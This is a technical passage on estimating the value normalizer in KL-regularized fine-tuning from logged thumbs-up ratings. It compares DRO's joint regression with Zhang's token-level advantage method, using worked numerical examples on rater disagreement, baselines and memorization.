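This fix does not work for thumbs ratings. On a prompt with a 5% approval rate, both percentiles are 0, so the estimated τ would also be 0. Besides, τ in single-response training sets how far the policy may move from the reference, and a developer has to choose it.

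For 0/1 ratings, predicting the success rate with cross-entropy is the most sensible of the three. Cross-entropy penalizes large underestimates on hard prompts, and its gradient with respect to the network's output (the log-odds) never exceeds 1 in size.

### When users disagree about the same response

With human ratings, all three losses overstate V*, as in the earlier coin-flip example. They average exp(r/τ) over individual ratings, but V* depends on each response's average rating.

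If every response to a prompt has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, the correct value is 0.5 at any τ, but a predictor trained on the raw ratings returns 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, every response starts with an average residual of −0.43, so training makes all the logged responses less likely even though they are no worse than any other response. If the logged responses are rare, their target probability is about 1/74 of their reference probability.

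A better predictor would not help, because the overall share of thumbs-up does not determine V*. That share is 50% for every prompt in this table.

| How users rate the responses | V* at τ = 1 | V* at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every response pleases half of users | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the responses please 70%, the other half 30% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Half the responses please everyone, the other half no one | 0.62 | 0.93 |

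A predictor trained on raw ratings gives the value in the last row for all three. The error is at most 0.12 at τ = 1, which may be tolerable, but at τ = 0.1 it can ruin training.

DRO's joint regression avoids this problem because its best-fit value averages the ratings rather than their exponentials. In the first row, that value stays at 0.5 and the policy does not change. In the second row, it rises from 0.5 to 0.63 as the policy shifts toward the better responses. For human ratings at small τ, this is a strong reason to learn the value and the policy together, despite the moving target and the risk of memorization.

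A separate predictor could also work if a reward model first estimated each response's average rating and the predictor then learned from the exponential of that estimate. But the reward model would have to distinguish responses that please 70% of users from those that please 30%, with only one rating for each. If it gave every response the same score, the predicted value would be 0.5 in all three rows.

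Agents face the same difficulty even when a program grades them perfectly. The coin flip in Zhang's example represents a tool that returns a random result, and the log-partition formula treats that result as if the policy could choose it.

### A token-level method without a normalizer

Zhang's main proposal avoids predicting V* altogether. It works on single tokens and, like the rest of KLPO, uses μ as the reference. For a partial response s and a next token a, define the advantage A(s,a) as the change in the expected final rating when μ writes a and then finishes the response itself. The target policy is

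π⁺(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s)·exp( A(s,a)/τ )

As in DRO, fitting this target by least squares requires a constant at each s. The best-fitting constant is the average of A − τ·log(π/μ) under μ. The advantage A averages to zero under μ, because the expected rating before a token is the average of the expected ratings after it, so the constant equals τ·KL(μ‖π) for the next token. Calculating it requires only the two models' next-token probabilities and no ratings.

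The advantages themselves are still unknown. Zhang shows that the final rating can replace them if the update for each token is

( r − τ·log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ) )·( ∇log π(a|s) − E_{b∼μ}[ ∇log π(b|s) ] )

The second bracket is the direction that makes the token more likely, minus the average of that direction over the tokens μ might have written. In the earlier example with a log that was 90% A, the average direction was 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 brings the average to zero, so subtracting a constant from the ratings doesn't change the average update. A wrong baseline again adds only noise, even with off-policy data. The same correction for whole responses would require averaging over every possible text.

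Noisy ratings and random tool results also average out because the update is linear in r. If every response has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, all advantages are zero and the target remains μ.

#### A different target

The product of the token targets does not generally equal the tilted optimum. In the earlier mathematics problem, a good first step leads to a right answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and both steps are equally likely under the reference. At τ = 1, the tilted optimum chooses the good step with probability 68.5%, and Zhang's target with probability 69.0%. At τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 90% for the tilted optimum and 99.97% for Zhang's target.

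The gap arises because advantages are calculated as if μ writes the rest of the solution. Under the tilted optimum, the later steps improve too, so a bad start is much less serious. Both policies succeed more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1, but Zhang's target is further from μ than necessary, so its KL-regularized score is 0.920, compared with 0.931 for the tilted optimum.

#### What the method requires

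Averaging over the tokens μ could have generated requires its full next-token distribution at every position, which is 25 million probabilities for a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000. Zhang offers a less demanding version that draws one extra token from μ at each position and uses it in place of the average. The extra tokens don't need to be continued or rated, and the update remains correct on average as long as they are independent of the logged response. A still less demanding approximation stores only the logged token's probability, but adding a constant to all ratings can then change the update again.

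The theory also assumes that the log is an unfiltered sample from a known μ. User ratings often violate this assumption. If dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, the rated responses no longer follow μ, so subtracting μ's average doesn't make the average direction zero.

Zhang reports no experiments with any of these methods and lists large-scale evaluation as a next step. Repeated training on a fixed log would be an important test, because the guarantee concerns the average over many responses, while a flexible model trained many times on one thumbs-up response can fit that response alone. At τ = 1, the update keeps raising the probability of each token in that response until it is e times the token's probability under μ, or as close to 1 as the model can make it, which for a long response amounts to memorizing the text.

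Zhang also derives a version with one residual for the whole response, which has the same average update:

r − τ·Σ_t [ log-ratio of token t + KL(μ‖π) at position t ]

On a single repeated record, this version stops much earlier, when the sum reaches r/τ. Subtracting a baseline b from the rating moves the stopping point to (r − b)/τ, so the value of b matters again once the model can fit individual records.
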